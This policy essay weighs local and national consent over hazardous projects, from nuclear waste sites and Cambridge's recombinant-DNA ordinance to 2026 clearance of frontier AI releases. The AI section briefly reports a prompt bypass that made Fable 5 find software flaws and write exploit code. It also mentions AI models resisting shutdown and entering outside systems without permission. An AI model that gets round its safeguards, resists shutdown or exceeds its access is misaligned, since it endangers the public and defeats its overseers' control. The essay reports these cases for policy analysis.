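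The ruling also helped Holtec, because Fasken had challenged its New Mexico licence in the same way (Stohr and Tillman, 2025, *Justices Back Temporary Texas Nuclear Waste Storage Site*). Holtec called the ruling a significant win. But New Mexico's governor promised to do everything possible to keep the waste out, and within months Holtec gave up the site because it saw no workable way forward in the state. The Texas project has its licence back, but nobody has built it, and the state's ban is still law.

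Holtec might well have beaten New Mexico's law in court. A federal appeals court struck down similar Utah laws in 2004 because they dealt with radiation safety. But a storage site needs roads, water, state permits and a government that cooperates for 40 years or more, and a company can hardly get all of those by suing. Holtec's intended customers, the power companies, would also have hesitated to send fuel to a state that might refuse the next shipment.

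### Water certification, a veto with a deadline

Section 401 of the Clean Water Act gives states a narrower veto that they have used much more often. If a project needs a federal licence or permit and may discharge into protected waters, the federal agency can't approve it until the state certifies that the discharge will meet water quality requirements. Authorised Native American tribes have the same power. The state can certify the project, refuse, or certify it with conditions that bind the developer. If the state does not act within a reasonable period of at most a year, it waives its right.

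The Constitution Pipeline would have carried gas 124 miles from Pennsylvania into New York. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses interstate gas pipelines, approved it in December 2014. But New York refused certification in April 2016, saying the company had not given enough information about how it would cross some 250 streams. An appeals court upheld this reasoning in 2017.

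But the company had first applied in 2013, then withdrawn and resubmitted its application twice at the state's request. Each time, New York treated the year as starting again. In 2019, after another court had rejected the same practice in a case about dams, FERC ruled that New York had run out of time and waived its right. New York's reason for refusing was good enough, but it had refused too late. The delay had already damaged the project, and the company cancelled the pipeline in February 2020.

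Some states have also widened what the review covers. When Washington State refused to certify a coal export terminal in 2017, it cited train traffic and noise as well as damage to wetlands. Lee Zeldin, who heads the Environmental Protection Agency, says states have "weaponized" certification against projects they dislike for other reasons.

The EPA issued a new rule on 2 December 2026. Under it, states may no longer ask applicants to withdraw and resubmit, may consider only whether the discharge will meet water quality requirements, and may change a certification only if the developer agrees (EPA, 2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026).

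A day later President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which goes further. National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA* explains that a state may now refuse an application only if clear and convincing evidence shows that no change to the project and no reasonable condition would make it meet the water standards, or if the application is still incomplete after the developer has had a chance to fix it. Each condition must be the least burdensome way to meet those standards. States still have a year to decide on most projects, but only nine months for interstate power lines and some gas projects. A state that misses the deadline waives its right to decide, and no court can review the waiver.

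The Act helps everyone by settling the dispute over restarting the clock, but its new burden of proof is harder to defend. Before, a developer who left doubts about its stream crossings risked a refusal. Now the state must prove that nothing could make the crossings acceptable, and it may have nine months to do so using information that mostly belongs to the developer. A state with too few hydrologists could lose its veto. *What BAAJA Would Do to Clean Water Act Section 401* (Legal Planet, 2026) calls the changes needless and section 401 a key protection for streams and rivers.

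The deadline also binds only the state agency. In May 2023, Washington certified the Goldendale project, which would store energy by pumping water between two reservoirs. An environmental group and the Yakama Nation appealed, and National Law Review's *Washington Court Requires Explicit Leakage Monitoring in CWA § 401 Certification* reports that a court did not rule until September 2026. The court upheld most of the certification but set it aside on one point, because the document did not expressly require the developer to monitor for leaks. The state could have avoided this by including a clear monitoring condition in 2023.

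### Drafting a veto and its override

A veto on stated grounds works best if the statute defines those grounds by a measurable effect or an activity that a court can recognise. "Discharges into the river" is a better boundary than "economic reasons". The statute should also say who decides whether a host's veto falls within the grounds. This is better left to a court with its own short deadline, because the host has little protection if the national agency that wants the project decides.

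The time limit for the host's decision should start when the application is complete, pause while the developer owes the host information, and never restart because somebody has resubmitted the same papers. If the host misses the deadline, its silence can reasonably count as consent to a power line, which the owner can take down. Silence shouldn't count as consent to buried waste, or anything else that nobody can recall, because a missed deadline is poor evidence that the host agreed.

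Who should be able to override a decision depends on how often the power will be needed. The 2026 Act widens FERC's authority to approve interstate power lines when state permitting does not move forward, as Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* reports. An agency can use this power case by case, which suits a line that crosses six states, any of which could block it. The wording needs care because a court ruled in 2009 that an earlier version of the power applied when a state delayed but not when it refused, and Congress did not change that until 2021.

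For a single site that will be hazardous for centuries, an elected legislature should decide. If most of its members represent places that would prefer to send their waste elsewhere, approval should require more than a simple majority. The legislature should vote after the safety finding, when it knows what it is imposing on the host, and should also have to find that no willing host has a suitable site. The same law should provide the land, the water and several years of funding, because an override that leaves these for later gives opponents many more chances to block the site.

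The host needs to receive something whether or not it agrees. The 1987 amendments offered a state $10 million a year before the waste arrived and $20 million a year afterwards, but only if it gave up its right to disapprove. Nevada never accepted. A state that expects to be overridden might take the money, but this condition makes the money look like payment for not objecting. A better scheme would pay for the host's own experts from the start and give a host that loses the vote the same benefits as one that consents, along with a lasting right to inspect the site.

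A host should also want its terms in a contract, because a later legislature can narrow or repeal a veto by ordinary law. Switzerland did this to Nidwalden, and Congress has now done it to every state under section 401. The power companies had signed contracts with the Energy Department, and when the government failed to collect their fuel as promised, the courts made it pay them billions. Nevada had only a statute, so it had no broken contract to sue over when Congress dropped the other two candidate sites in 1987.

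## Local consent when the hazard can spread: recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops

Most of the danger from a waste repository stays near the site, so the people who vote on it are roughly the people at risk. Engineered microbes and pollen from genetically modified crops can travel. If a town accepts a laboratory that works with such microbes, it also accepts a risk for people who had no vote. Refusing the laboratory may still leave the town facing much the same risk from one next door.

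Suppose a laboratory would bring a town of 100,000 people $5 million a year in wages and taxes. An escaped organism could infect anyone in the surrounding region of 5 million people, and the expected damage is $50 million a year. The town has 2 per cent of the region's people, so it would bear about $1 million of the damage and would gain by approving the laboratory, even though the laboratory costs the region ten times what it brings the town. If the town refuses and the laboratory opens five kilometres away, residents face nearly the same risk without the money. A town can also wrongly refuse research whose benefits would go mostly to patients elsewhere.

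### Cambridge and the engineered bacteria

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from one organism to the DNA of another, often a bacterium that then copies them as it multiplies. In 1974 many molecular biologists voluntarily put off experiments they thought might be hazardous, and the next year scientists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss how the work could proceed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much American biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that ranked laboratories by physical containment, from P1, the least strict, to P4, but gave host communities no say.

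Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the university announced a public meeting about the building in a newspaper's classified section, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected, and a Boston weekly put the dispute on its cover. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years, then called hearings. He asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated area than in one of the country's most crowded cities.

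Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, had wondered why anyone would talk only about Cambridge, since people came to Harvard from all over. If an organism escaped, he said, "we might as well be talking about the world". He wanted to calm residents, but his point was also a good reason why neither Harvard nor Cambridge should decide alone. Critics of the research argued in a statement printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) that laboratory workers could settle the rules for risks that only they ran, but that the public had to decide about risks to itself. That principle doesn't settle which public should decide when an organism could spread beyond Cambridge.

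The council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976. It then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to *Current Opinion*, an article by Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that criticised the research. The council later extended the moratorium by three months and then by another 30 days.

### The citizens' review board

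The council also asked for a board to study the hazards. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), James Sullivan, the city manager, explained how he had chosen the board's members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the supporters and opponents to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, reasoning that the city faced the question only because scientists disagreed, and that few who understood the subject were undecided. He instead chose residents from different parts of the city.

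The board's members included a doctor, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a nun and a former mayor. None had experience of biological research, according to Cambridge Day, a local newspaper. They weren't all neutral, since the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky was close to Science for the People. The board could hire consultants and request laboratory plans from Harvard and MIT. Sullivan told it to consider whether P3 research might harm public health "within the City", which left out people who lived outside it.

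The members ran the board like a jury, with each side presenting its case. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The board wrote that its broad membership had kept worries about universities losing grants or researchers out of its deliberations.

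Scientists on both sides praised the result. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* quotes George Wald, a biologist who opposed the research, saying the board had educated itself successfully and "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, liked the spirit of the report but thought its main extra precaution was strict enough for a P4 laboratory. Praise from opponents is good evidence that the procedure was fair, but weaker evidence that the board was right about the risk, because lay members can judge only the arguments they hear and, according to Cambridge Day, the supporters argued more skilfully.

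The council turned nearly all the recommendations into law on 7 February 1977. Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), P3 experiments had to use a weakened organism, such as a strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. The ordinance banned any experiment that needed more containment than P3. Institutions had to write a safety manual, train their staff, test the organisms for antibiotic resistance and try to detect whether any survived in workers' intestines. They also had to report unusual illnesses. A new city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. Violations carried a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

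After his proposal for a complete ban on the research failed, Vellucci joined the unanimous final vote for the ordinance. Barbara Ackermann, a councillor who had guided the ordinance through, said the city could not stop the research. She predicted that if scientists couldn't work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

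Some of the work did move, but to established laboratories. Harvard biologists borrowed space at MIT and at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York while they waited for their own building. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared that Cambridge's rules would delay him, cloned genes at Porton Down, a British biological warfare research centre. Such a move could make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on how good the new laboratory's containment was, and Cambridge had no way to choose which.

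### What the ordinance caused

Cambridge Day reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the ordinance, the strictest of its kind in the country, created an unexpectedly friendly environment for business and anchored the industry there. Part of this claim is probably true.

The best evidence comes from companies' choices in the early 1980s. Biogen, a new company with several founders from Harvard and MIT, wanted a laboratory near both universities. An executive reported internally that he had found no suitable site in neighbouring Somerville and that officials in another city, Malden, had raised concerns. Cambridge had stricter rules, but "the battle […] has been fought" there. The Genetics Institute, another company, first tried to open in Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. About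 200 residents came to a meeting, the aldermen would not issue a permit, and the company gave up the site. It met more protests in Boston and settled in Cambridge in 1982.

Scheffler also found that lenders and landlords asked the city for proof that a company had passed the city's review. He explains in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) that investors would pay for scientists, but companies needed bank loans for buildings, and bankers worry about whether a factory will still have its permits and sewer connection in ten years. By 2024 about 90 communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules, many at the industry's urging.

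But the 1977 ordinance doesn't fully explain why the companies grew in Cambridge. The city accidentally repealed it in 1978, and nobody seems to have noticed until Biogen applied in 1980. The companies grew under a revised version, which the council passed in 1981 after long negotiations with Biogen. Biogen accepted inspections and fees, and in return the city dropped the idea of reviewing the company's whole permit in public every year. Cambridge also had empty land and wanted tax revenue. When Biogen asked to expand in 1982, no residents came to object.

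The ordinance may therefore be why a company that already wanted to be near Harvard and MIT chose Cambridge over the next town, but the universities would have drawn the industry to the Boston area without it. California's industry also flourished, and companies there often looked for towns with lenient rules.

The case also did not test how well local consent protects outsiders. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president later took samples from the sewers. The company said the organism was harmless, and Cambridge Day notes that nobody has linked any public health crisis to recombinant DNA research. If the early fears had been justified, Cambridge would have imposed the remaining risk on neighbouring towns that its board had no duty to consider.

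### One safety finding, 27 decisions about planting

The European Union separates the question of whether a crop is safe from whether a country wants it. A company applies for one authorisation to sell genetically modified seed across the whole EU. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks to health and the environment, and the European Commission then asks the member states to vote. If there is no qualified majority for or against, the Commission can decide.

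Before 2015, a European government that disliked an approved crop could ban it under a safeguard clause meant for new evidence of danger. According to World Grain, the food safety authority found that the science did not justify these bans, but the Commission let them continue. European governments had to describe their objections as scientific, whatever their real reasons, much as California had to describe its objection to nuclear plants as economic.

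The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) gave member governments a more honest option. While an application is pending, a government may ask the company, without giving a reason, to exclude the country. The company has 30 days to respond. If it refuses, the government can still ban the crop after the EU authorises it, but only on grounds that do not conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment, such as land use, farm policy or farmers' incomes. Norway's criteria for gene technology allow similar considerations, but there one authority applies them alongside safety.

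Nineteen countries used the directive in 2015 to restrict cultivation in all or part of their territory. AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015) reports that this did not change what was grown, because none of the five countries then growing modified maize was among them. *National prohibitions*, a page by the German food safety agency BVL, reports that Germany asked applicants to exclude its territory from every pending authorisation and that none objected. Companies probably gave up few sales by agreeing, so they had little reason to object.

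Dobbs (2015) describes the directive as a compromise that was also meant to unblock authorisations, since governments that could refuse a crop at home would have less reason to block it for everyone. That aim largely failed. A decade later, European farmers could still grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize first approved in 1998. A government may vote against a crop because its voters dislike the technology, and the right to ban the crop at home doesn't remove that reason.

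Unlike Cambridge's ordinance, the directive addresses spread. Since April 2017, a country that grows modified crops has had to take measures near its borders to stop them spreading into a neighbour that bans them, unless geography makes this unnecessary. For example, a Spanish farmer might have to leave a wide gap between modified maize and a French field. The neighbour's ban therefore places a duty on the country where the risk begins. But the opt-out covers only planting. In October 2015 the European Parliament rejected a proposal to let governments also ban authorised products in food and animal feed, so farmers in a country that bans growing a modified crop may still feed it to their animals.

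The latest law narrows member states' right to refuse. In June 2026 Parliament approved a regulation on plants made with new genomic techniques, which mostly means gene editing. Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories* explains that plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could also produce will need no risk assessment, and member states cannot opt out of them. Plants with more complex changes stay under the existing rules, and governments can still ban them. IP Helpdesk (2026) reports that the regulation should apply from mid-2028.

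Removing the opt-out for the simpler plants is hard to reconcile with the directive's reasoning. In 2015 a government could refuse a crop for reasons unrelated to safety, and those reasons still apply to a plant that resembles a conventional one. A small farm, for example, could lose its market to an edited variety as easily as to any other. The removal is easier to defend on practical grounds, because inspectors may be unable to tell such a plant from an ordinary one, so a country could hardly enforce a ban.

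### County bans in the United States

American counties have tried to ban genetically modified crops, as European governments are allowed to do, but with less success. In March 2004 voters in Mendocino County, California, passed the first such ban in a US county. State legislators considered a bill to override county bans but did not pass it, and Mendocino's ban survived.

In Jackson County, Oregon, growers of organic seed worried that pollen from modified sugar beets would fertilise their crops and make the seed unsaleable. Voters banned modified crops in May 2014. Oregon had removed counties' power to regulate seeds the year before, but it had exempted Jackson because the county's measure was already heading for the ballot. Two alfalfa farms sued, arguing that the ban violated a state law protecting farming. A federal judge upheld the ban in 2015, partly because the same law allows action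 against farming practices that damage other commercial crops. A settlement then let the farmers keep their existing alfalfa for several years. Voters in neighbouring Josephine County passed a similar ban on the same day in 2014, but Josephine had no exemption, and a state judge struck its ban down in 2016.

Hawaii's counties had more at stake because seed companies use the islands' warm climate to grow several generations of a crop in a year. Hawaii County restricted modified crops in 2013, and Maui's voters approved a moratorium in 2014. A federal appeals court ruled against both in November 2016. It held that federal law prevents a county from banning modified plants that the Agriculture Department still regulates as possible plant pests, such as those in field trials. Federal law does not prevent a local ban once the department has released a crop from that regulation. But the court found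 that Hawaii's legislature had meant only the state to regulate harmful plants, so state law barred the counties from restricting those crops.

The judges in these cases mainly asked which government had the power to act, rather than how far pollen travels. Two Oregon counties that faced much the same hazard got opposite rulings because of an exemption. Massachusetts gave its cities more freedom to regulate. In a case about a firm that studied toxic chemicals for the Defense Department, the state's highest court held that federal law did not displace a stricter local health rule. A legislature that wants local consent to count should therefore write the power to withhold it into the statute, because a county may otherwise discover after a vote that it never had that power.

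### A cloud experiment on an aircraft carrier

In spring 2024, researchers from the University of Washington sprayed tiny particles of sea salt across the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that serves as a museum in Alameda, California. They were testing a device that might one day brighten clouds over the ocean so that they reflect more sunlight and cool the planet. Hiar (2024) notes in *Geoengineering faces a local vote with global consequences* that this was the country's first outdoor experiment of its kind, and that its future depended on the city council of Alameda, which has 77,000 residents.

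In early May, the city told the researchers to stop. It had no special power over climate experiments, but it was the pier's landlord and said the project violated the museum's lease. Its own experts found that the spray posed little to no risk, according to the Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*. All five council members nevertheless voted to reject the experiment on 5 June. The City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) lists their concerns. Nobody had notified the city or the public beforehand, the researchers had not approached the regional air and water regulators, and the council wanted more analysis of the health effects, especially because young people visited the area.

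The complaint about notice is strong, because people who may breathe an experimental spray should be told beforehand. The health objection is weaker, given what the experts found. Neither objection addresses whether anyone should learn to alter clouds on a large scale, the question that made the experiment famous. The test was far too small to change the climate, so Alameda was not deciding whether to accept a global risk.

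In *City of Alameda puts a stop* (2024), Hughes and Rangani, who oppose geoengineering, call the vote a decision to deny consent. The vote applied only to spraying on one pier, and the researchers could look for another. Approval would have been limited to that pier too, so if a government later brightened clouds across an ocean and changed the rainfall in another country, it could not cite that approval as a defence.

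### Three things a community may be asked to accept

A council that votes yes may be consenting to a facility, to the use of a product within its territory, or to a risk that crosses its borders. These differ in who is exposed and in whether a refusal would protect them.

Consent to a facility covers its effects on neighbours. Alameda could keep the spray off its pier by refusing consent. A town could likewise accept or refuse a data centre's noise and water use, but its vote would not show whether the models trained there were safe.

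Consent to use within a territory lets a government decide what people there may do with a product. Germany can forbid farmers to plant a maize that the EU has found safe, on the ground that it wants a different kind of farming. A state could similarly forbid its schools to use a nationally licensed chatbot, for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Such a ban works only as far as the state can detect the use. The state could check what software a school buys, but a model downloaded to a student's laptop is as hard to police as a gene-edited plant that looks like any other.

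Local refusal barely reduces a risk that can cross borders. If an AI model helped someone make a dangerous virus and release it in one state, the virus could spread to every other state, including any that had banned the model. A town that refused to host the data centre would gain no protection if the developer trained the same model elsewhere. Even if the town agreed, it would have no right to accept the danger for anyone else.

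An authority that decides on risks that can spread should answer to as many of the exposed people as possible. For a frontier model this means at least a national government, but even a national government, like a town that hosts a laboratory, answers to only some of the people exposed. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people but would collect much of the profit from an American model. A national safety finding should therefore count harm abroad as well as at home, and governments would need international agreements to ensure this.

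Local bodies can still contribute to these decisions. Cambridge's board raised questions about sewers, laboratory workers and monitoring that the national guidelines had treated lightly, and its extra precautions protected people in Boston too. A statute could let a host add such safety conditions to a facility on its territory, but not waive national ones. It should also require every consent to state what it covers, so that a developer can't present a town's permission for a building as public acceptance of the model inside.

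## How frontier AI releases are cleared now, and what has been proposed

In June 2026, the US government began deciding which frontier models could go on sale, although Congress had passed no law on releasing them. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 18 days, then asked OpenAI to offer one of its own models to a few customers first. Both actions came within weeks of a presidential order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. China makes companies pass a security review before they offer a chatbot to the public. The European Union lets companies release a model first but can act against it afterwards.

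Most of the proposals now before Congress would let officials stop a release but would not create a licence, so a model would go on sale unless officials acted in time.

### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. Some US officials then spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), took a different approach. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

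The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The two sides can then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, for example to protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before these partners get the model, so the public may have to wait considerably longer than 30 days.

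The designation depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside the framework. Because the tests are classified, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models to pass the tests, but also for outsiders to judge whether the government applies them consistently.

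Section 3(c) does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this limit applies only to that section's powers, and the order elsewhere preserves the agencies' existing legal powers. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if the government kept a model for 60 days instead of 30.

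### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. Amazon researchers then found that certain prompts could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The order let Americans keep using the models, but Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

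The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, concludes that the department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to stop US companies from supplying chip technology to particular Chinese buyers. It had never used one so broadly, against every foreign national.

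A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the danger was small. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Anthropic was testing its own product, although it says government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

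On 26 June the department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. According to Baran (2026) in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the letter relied on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department reserved the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

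The letter therefore contained more explanation than Sexton's complaint about the government's silence would suggest, but another developer could not learn from it what test results to aim for. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more of customers' harmless coding requests.

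Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score how serious a bypass is. The draft has four criteria: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if much weaker models could do the same. A licensing authority could use a scale like this to decide when to suspend a model. The authority should set the cut-off itself, because the companies drafting the scale would lose sales if a bypass scored high enough to trigger a suspension.

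### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing an unnamed source, reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of government-approved partners. One office advises the president on cybersecurity and the other on science and technology. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

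The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) that OpenAI sent the government the names of possible customers and received feedback on them.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from cyber defenders and ordinary customers. OpenAI reported that in its tests the strongest version had found flaws in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. The model therefore stayed below the most serious cyber threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy. OpenAI said it was releasing the model in phases partly because such thresholds can't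 capture every way people might use a model.

On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given the "green light" for a wide launch (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. The company also said it had received the government's approval, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

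The public waited only 13 days, while the Kemmerer reactor spent 22 months under review. The government's speed depended on one company's talks with senior officials. A smaller developer might not get a meeting with two cabinet secretaries, and the process didn't guarantee a decision by any date.

### A secret framework and a public accord

According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework required by the June order in early August but declined to publish it. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but much less reason to hide who makes a decision, how long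 it should take, and what a developer can do if it disagrees.

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the government published. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. At each company, an internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor will check it again, and an independent board committee will oversee the results.

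The accord's audits could catch a company that neglects its own safety rules. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements and gives no official the power to refuse a release. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

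### Whether the United States now licenses models

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now has a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". In June the government showed it could take a leading model off the market overnight. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI for a limited release, and OpenAI agreed. It then influenced which customers got the model and when everyone else could have it. The center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits. For example, officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and refuse the other.

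Some critics with different politics agree that the result is a form of licensing. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI developers as companies, calls it an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan report that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime".

The administration bases its case on the June order, in which it disclaims mandatory licensing and promises not to stifle innovation with burdensome rules. The framework is formally voluntary, and OpenAI also described its limited preview as voluntary. According to the official account in Fox Business, the government imposed the export controls because of how one company had behaved, and lifted them once the company had made security commitments. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes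 Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which is harder to reconcile with the administration's position.

The two cases differ under Biber and Ruhl's definition of a permit. From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic faced something very close to a licence. If Just Security is right about the law, a statute gave the Commerce Department discretion over whether to let foreigners use the models, and they could not do so without its permission. Court review was the weakest feature, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual review of agency action, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

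GPT-5.6 did not need a licence in this sense. The government made a request, and no known statute prohibited OpenAI from launching the model without clearance. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and a company that expects an export order if it declines a request may treat the request as a command. It would also have no government refusal to appeal against. ABC was in a similar position when it changed its programmes before the FCC had decided anything about its licences.

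The informal system is also a weak way to prevent harm, because it works best on companies that want to stay on good terms with the government and that run their models on their own servers. US export rules generally exclude information that is already public, so the government would struggle to apply them to a model whose weights anyone can download. In theory, a developer could avoid an order by publishing its weights first.

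### Bills to stop a release

The most developed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) dates its introduction to 23 July, citing the congressional record, while Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) puts it in June. The table compares the bill's emergency power with three other proposals that Crowell & Moring describe.

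| Proposal | Who decides | Condition | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | The activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | The developer may proceed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | The system has caused one of certain catastrophic incidents | The system keeps running |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Congress | Federal safeguards must exist before anyone may build models that can improve themselves | The prohibition continues |
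| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress | A new federal safety agency must exist before advanced development resumes | The pause continues |

The FRONTIER Act would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that officials could change. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework covering, among other things, how they decide whether to deploy a model. The largest would also have to hire independent auditors. The licences mentioned in the bill are for these auditors. A developer could release a model without anyone's approval, as long as it met its other duties.

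The emergency power is broader than most existing controls in one respect, because the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model's development or internal use as well as its public release. But the Secretary would first have to find that catastrophic harm was imminent, so a model would stay on sale if the evidence were ambiguous. For example, government testers might find that a new model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, but have no evidence that anyone was trying. A court might reasonably doubt that the harm was imminent, even though it could be catastrophic.

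The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown once a system had caused a catastrophic incident. A shutdown could stop an AI system that was attacking hospitals from reaching more of them, but it would not help the hospitals already attacked, and it would do little about a virus that had already left the laboratory.

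The proposal that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. The pause could lead to a licensing system only if Congress also gave the new agency power to approve models.

Which models the ban covers would depend heavily on its definition of superintelligence. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a person tries to shut the model down. Developers have already reported that some models entered outside systems without permission. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban might cover models already in use. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer could dispute each one, and a very dangerous model might fall outside the ban because it didn't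 meet one of them.

Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place. It would also impose criminal penalties on company employees who deploy "unauthorized systems". That phrase implies that systems could be authorised, so the ban might become a licensing requirement once the safeguards exist. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify models. This would amount to licensing only if developers could not sell a model that had failed or skipped the tests.

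Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI wants a repeatable process for future releases. Both companies would benefit from predictable rules, and their support does not show what those rules should be. A power to block could mean mandatory approval before every release or an emergency order used once in ten years.

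#### Courts, states and the next Congress

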